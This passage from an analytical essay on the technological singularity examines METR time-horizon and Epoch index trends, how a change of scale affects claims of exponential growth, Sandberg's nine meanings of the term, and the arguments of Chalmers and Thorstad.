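|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 0.25 | 88% | 1,092 hours |
| 0.125 | 95% | about 8,200 years |
| 0 | 98% | infinite |

The last step raises the success rate on these tasks by three percentage points and the horizon from thousands of years to infinity. One new model could make that step. Ord's result that a singularity needs ever shorter rounds of improvement does not apply here, because it assumes each round adds a finite amount to the measure.

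An AI with an infinite horizon would still be momentous, since it could finish software projects of any length. But that horizon would apply only to the kinds of task METR tests, and results on other work are less impressive. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied.

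### Epoch's index and the choice of scale

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The number α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from a large table of scores.

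The index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, which is compatible with the exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Suppose the index gains 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles with every five points. The horizon then doubles every four months, and the straight line and the exponential describe the same progress. Lewis thinks the real charts are related in much the same way, and essentially show the same trend on different vertical axes.

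Asking whether Epoch's index itself grows exponentially is meaningless because its zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 on an early version to 150 now only because Epoch changed the scale. A rise from 135 to 150 is 11%, but subtracting 130 from every score would make it a rise from 5 to 20, or 300%.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so data can support or refute the claim that the horizon doubles every four months. But each doubling isn't necessarily an equal gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Treating ability as proportional to the horizon would also be strange because, as Lewis notes, the step from Claude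 Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then be a bigger advance than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5.

The claim that AI is improving exponentially is incomplete without a stated measure, just as the claim that chess programs improve linearly depends on measuring them by Elo rating.

### What survives a change of scale

The next table shows what happens to several claims about a measure that keeps rising when one switches to its logarithm or to a percentage capped at 100%.

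| Claim about the original measure | On a logarithmic scale | On a percentage scale |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is ahead of model B | still true | still true |
| AI passes a given level in 2027 | still true | still true |
| Growth is exponential | growth is linear | growth slows near the ceiling |
| Growth is faster than exponential | may be false | false in the long run |
| The measure becomes infinite in 2030 | still true | it reaches a finite value in 2030 |

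Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so any singularity falls on the same date in both, and either can be used to look for one. The time horizon and the success rate are not similar, so an infinite value of one can correspond to a finite value of the other.

Changing the scale used to measure AI capability doesn't change the date a threshold is reached, as long as the new scale ranks the models in the same order. For example, the first AI that can complete a month-long software project with a 50% success rate will arrive on the same day whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or index points. But the predicted date depends on which scale forecasters use to extend the trend.

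Claims of acceleration are harder to interpret. From August to October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The calculation includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

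The figure of 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes on a capabilities index, so it doesn't depend on where Epoch set the zero or on the overall size of a point. It would, however, change if points near the top of the index represented smaller gains than points lower down. Lewis says nobody can rule this out, because the size of a point depends on the logistic function Epoch assumes and on the benchmarks people happen to build. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that the three measures that showed an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

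Even if the acceleration is real and general, it is not yet evidence of a singularity at a particular date. If the index now rises twice as fast and continues at that pace, a time horizon tied to it would double every two months instead of every four, but it would still be finite at every date. The AI 2027 curve requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, so forecasters would need to see it shrink several more times, on tasks long enough to measure the change.

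## What kind of claim a singularity claim is

Forecasters have to decide what would count as a singularity before they can look for signs of one in data on AI. Sandberg collected nine meanings of the term, and they differ so much that a trend supporting one can be irrelevant to another.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

The first two columns of the table follow Sandberg's list. The other three work out what each claim implies.

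| Meaning | What it asserts | Needs infinity? | Is an exponential trend evidence for it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | no | yes | doubling times that lengthen for decades |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | no | weak: a growing number of researchers gives the same curve | better tools that bring no faster progress for the same research effort |
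| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems build still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop | no | weak: people have driven the trends so far | gains that shrink with each generation |
| Superintelligence | Minds far beyond the human level appear | no | only about the date, and only if the trend measures the right ability | a ceiling on machine ability near the human level |
| Prediction horizon | People cannot predict the future from present knowledge | no | no | forecasts about the later period that prove accurate |
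| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | no | no | existing institutions that absorb powerful AI without changing in kind |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | no | no | growth that slows smoothly, without a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows a logistic curve, and the singularity is the point where it stops speeding up | no | weak: an early logistic curve looks exponential | growth that keeps speeding up after the proposed date |
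| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time | yes | no: an exponential stays finite | any limit on the quantity |

Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception he gives is Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches a state of infinite information at its end. Anyone living in that universe would experience an infinite amount of time before the end came.

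Some of the other meanings don't require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. Suppose nearly all people score between 90 and 110 on some test, and the best machine scores 20 and gains two points a year. For 35 years it does worse than almost everyone, and people who pay little attention to differences at that level see no progress. It then passes through the human range in ten years. Its arrival looks sudden even though it never improved any faster, and if it keeps improving at the same rate, it will eventually be far more intelligent than any person.

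Sandberg adds that a singularity might be local, involving one system or a small group, or involve the whole economy. It might take place on any timescale from that of computers to that of history. Two people who predict an intelligence explosion can therefore expect very different events.

### Three schools and how people mix them

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

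| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future |
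| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene |

Yudkowsky thought the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such prediction. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the predicted progress is too slow, because progress would speed up once machines did the work. Yudkowsky complained that people blend the three schools into "Singularity paste".

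Here is a small example of the mixture:

1. Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for decades, so the singularity is coming.
2. The singularity will be a break in human history.
3. Therefore a break in human history is coming.

The evidence in line 1 supports accelerating change, but line 2 is about a phase transition. With these two meanings written out, line 1 is the claim that computing power will probably keep growing, and line 2 is the claim that a shift to a new form of organisation would be a break in history. The argument needs a further premise to connect them, that enough cheap computing will cause such a shift, and a chart of computing prices provides no evidence for that.

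Critics can make the same mistake in reverse when they prove that nothing in technology can become infinite and conclude from this that machines will never surpass people.

### Laws, trends, models and metaphors

Kurzweil calls accelerating returns a law, but a law should rule out some possible outcomes. Because he expects a new method of computing to take over whenever an old one is exhausted, he can always explain a slowdown as the gap between two methods. To make the law testable, he would have to say how long such a gap may last. Without that limit, he has a trend fitted to past data and an expectation that it will continue.

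Models such as Solomonoff's are conditional. The date of the singularity follows mathematically from their assumptions, so a critic has to show that an assumption is false in the real world.

Describing the singularity as a phase transition is closer to a metaphor. In one version, separate systems join into a larger one with a higher level of control. Single cells did this when they formed multicellular organisms, and humanity might do the same and become a "super-organism". Sandberg considers this model largely qualitative and says the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. The comparison may suggest what to look for, but it does not give a date or a probability.

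### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher Chalmers gives the most explicit conditional argument. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ as a machine more intelligent than any person, and AI++ as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
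3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, since people or machines might not want to take the next step.

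The premises don't include an exponential trend. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was the main bottleneck, so he considered the hardware trend a poor guide to dates.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In his later reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Even then, observers would always find themselves on one of the lucky planets, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily.

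The second premise requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it smarter either. Chalmers expects machine learning or artificial evolution to be extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve a program.

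The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. If the 10% gain instead halves with each successor, intelligence rises by only about 21% in total.

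One commentator, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, objected that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes more than ordinary computers can. Chalmers answered that this limit still allows large differences in intelligence, because mice and Einstein may belong to the same computational class. He was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it.

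A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a good test of the intelligence explosion thesis. A "superteacher" is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this conclusion. Chalmers thinks the argument fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the brain's limits would eventually bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that machine design is different.

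### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and he argues that nobody has shown it would. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt.

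Growth economists had already raised two of these objections, that ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks slow growth. Thorstad adds evidence from medicine, where American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Progress also faces physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

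Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

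Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, because many of Turing's more intelligent contemporaries could not have done what he did.

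Thorstad also criticises a model by Bostrom in which intelligence I grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposes that constant effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. Exponential growth under constant effort means that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If the AI system then supplies the effort in proportion to its own intelligence, dI/dt is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

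Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. The research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This correction is important, but it doesn't prevent a singularity in the model. If capacity doubled every two years, it rose about three million-fold over that period, so the effort per doubling grew roughly with the fifth root of capacity. If machines do the research and their output rises in proportion to chip capacity, each doubling of capacity doubles the available effort, while the next doubling needs only about 15% more effort than the last. Growth is still hyperbolic, with an exponent of 1.8 instead of 2.

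Thorstad's last reason is a stronger objection, because gains that rise only with the logarithm of computing power would prevent an explosion, as Felten argued. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, as the dispute over chess ratings showed. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of performance that has risen exponentially. A year later, METR published one, the time horizon. This only partly answers his challenge, because doubling the time horizon need not mean doubling intelligence.

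The two philosophers also set different standards for speed. Thorstad points out that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he thinks is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's third premise allows decades, so the same exponential growth could satisfy it.

Chalmers argues that even if intelligence has a nearby ceiling, machines could still become faster and more numerous. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too, since the Manhattan Project also needed factories and experiments.

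### The comparison with religion

People often compare believers in the singularity to religious believers, apparently to disparage them, according to a post for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Some call the singularity "the rapture for nerds", and some academics describe belief in superintelligent machines as "fideistic", or based on faith. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, called the singularity a religion created mostly by people who had succeeded with computers. In the passage reproduced in *The notion of singularity ... is a religion* (2019), he objects to treating it as a saviour or judgment day that will free people from "messy, mortal suffering".

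The comparison between singularity beliefs and religion has some merit. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes communities that deride religion and aim to perfect human rationality, yet return to religious themes and stories. Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines obviously resembles the older hope of eternal life.

A wish for immortality doesn't make any of Chalmers's premises false. Someone might believe in a singularity because she fears death and still have a good argument for it, just as a chip company's financial interest in Moore's law didn't stop transistors from shrinking. Yudkowsky complained that people who dismiss the singularity as "geek religion" have usually understood none of the three schools. Motives matter more when we take a forecast on trust. If a futurist says the singularity will come in his lifetime and gives no reasons we can check, his wish to see it is a good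 reason to discount the forecast.

The charge of fideism, or relying on faith, is more serious because it concerns believers' evidence rather than their motives. Nobody has observed superintelligence or can prove that it will come, but the same is true of any forecast of something new. A better test is whether believers say what would change their minds and then change them, rather than counting both faster and slower progress as confirmation. Lifland met this test when he moved his median date for a superhuman coder by more than two years after a critic found errors in his model.

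Ito also raises the familiar objection that apparent exponentials usually turn out to be S-curves. This objection has nothing to do with religion, and people who believe in a singularity still have to answer it, whatever anyone's motives are.

### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He also described progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical to people facing forward and flat to people looking back. The curve describes accelerating change, and a takeoff suggests the start of an intelligence explosion. Being past an event horizon should mean that nobody can predict what comes next, but Altman predicted what AI systems and robots would do over the following years. His essay therefore best fits the first meaning,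 accelerating change, although the curve he described has no point where a singularity could begin.

Elon Musk also said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Whether a statement like this is true depends on the meaning:

- **Accelerating change** began long ago, so the announcement is not news.
- **Self-improving technology** is not new either. Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, points out that machines are already heavily involved in designing other machines.
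- **An intelligence explosion**, in Yudkowsky's strong sense, begins when each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size. The economists who estimated this feedback in 2026 thought it was probably still too weak.
- **An inflexion point** is hard to recognise until growth has slowed for some time.
- **Infinite progress** has not begun in any field that people can measure.

We therefore learn little from an announcement unless the speaker says which meaning they intend. The intelligence explosion is the most interesting of the five meanings, because people disagree about it and measurements could settle the question.

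### Whether to keep the word

Tyler wants futurists to drop the word "singularity" because it suggests that something becomes infinite or happens only once. He doesn't think machines will overtake people on any single date, because people differ widely in intelligence and machines already far exceed us at some tasks while lagging at others. He also thinks that how far ahead we can predict depends on the event, since some events are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable over billions of years. In his view, saying that the technological singularity will occur in a particular year is about as silly as saying that the sociological singularity occurred in the 1960s.

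He would go back to Good's term, "intelligence explosion", which he thinks suits a process that starts exponentially and later peters out. Chalmers defends the word "singularity". He writes that the name is "not altogether inappropriate" if machines push speed and intelligence to the limits of physics in a short time, even though nothing becomes infinite. He uses it for Good's feedback loop, whether or not the loop leads to infinity.

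There is a strong case for using Good's term, "intelligence explosion", for claims about machines designing better machines, because it names the mechanism and doesn't imply an infinity. But it can't replace "singularity" everywhere. Vinge's prediction horizon could follow from a single superhuman machine that never improves itself, and the inflexion point is where growth begins to slow. "Singularity" is still useful as a name for the whole debate, which is how Sandberg uses it. In an argument, it is safer to state the specific claim, such as "by 2045, machines will do all AI research without human help", because readers can then ask what evidence supports it and what would count against it.
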